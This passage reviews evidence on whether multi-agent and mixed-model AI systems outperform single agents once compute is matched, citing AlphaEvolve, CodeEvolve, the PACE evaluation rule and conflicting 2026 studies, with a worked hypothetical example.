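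The team removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In the search for faster matrix multiplication, a version with only a small model did significantly worse than the full system, averaged over three runs. The team did not include a version with only the strong model, so the test does not show that a mixture beats the strong model at equal compute.

Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve, and users can combine at most two models. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives an example with 90% of calls going to a Flash model and 10% to a Pro model. If a Pro call takes ten times as much compute as a Flash call, the Pro calls use 53% of the total. For experiments created since 26 October 2026, the default has been one model, Gemini 4 Argon, and earlier defaults were single Flash models. Users therefore get a mixture only if they choose one, and the reference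 gives no results to show whether a mixture is better.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. That comparison relied on published scores, so it doesn't show which system uses compute better. With matched budgets, CodeEvolve beat two other open systems on 6 of 9 problems.

### Separating mixing from extra spending

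To find out whether mixing models helps, a laboratory needs four results on the same tasks. Suppose it gets these:

| System | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One strong agent | 1 unit | 40% |
| One strong agent | 4 units | 52% |
| Team of strong agents | 4 units | 55% |
| Strong planner with cheap workers | 4 units | 60% |

The mixed team scores 20 points more than the single agent with 1 unit of compute. Of those, 12 come from extra compute, 3 from dividing the work and 5 from mixing models. A reader who saw only the first and last rows would attribute all 20 points to using a mixed team.

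*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for judging whether teamwork produced a gain. A test supports a gain only if the comparison system had at least as many resources as the team. It rules out a gain if a comparison system with no more resources than the team did at least as well.

The paper applies this rule to nine published studies. In one, a single run averaged 67.0%, and a majority vote on five agents' opening answers averaged 74.7%. Having the agents then debate used more tokens and lowered the average to 71.5%. By the paper's formula, two rounds among five agents can use as many tokens as 20 separate answers when prompts and answers are equally long.

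Across the studies, multi-agent systems beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than repeated sampling. On average, they scored 4.2 percentage points lower than sampled or budget-matched alternatives. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for questions that require combining several facts. Given the same number of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat five kinds of multi-agent system, except when the single agents had trouble using the information in their context.

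Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a partial explanation. If every agent sees the same information, their messages can't add anything new, although the extra computing may still help. Anthropic's worker agents read different sources, so they can bring the lead agent facts it didn't have. But different information isn't enough, because in the paper's test, agents with different pieces of evidence did worse after debating than random guessing among four choices.

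*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds the opposite. In its tests, well-tuned multi-agent systems used compute more efficiently than single agents, and the best was mixture-of-agents, in which one model combines answers from several others. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents did no better than voting with the same number of tokens on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The studies may disagree partly because they measure resource use differently, since token counts ignore the time chips spend moving data.

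Much of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, where voting is easy, but research plans and written proofs can't be counted as votes. For such work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team against several independent attempts combined by one further model call, with both given the same total number of tokens. If the team does no better, the laboratory can use the independent attempts and avoid the extra coordination.
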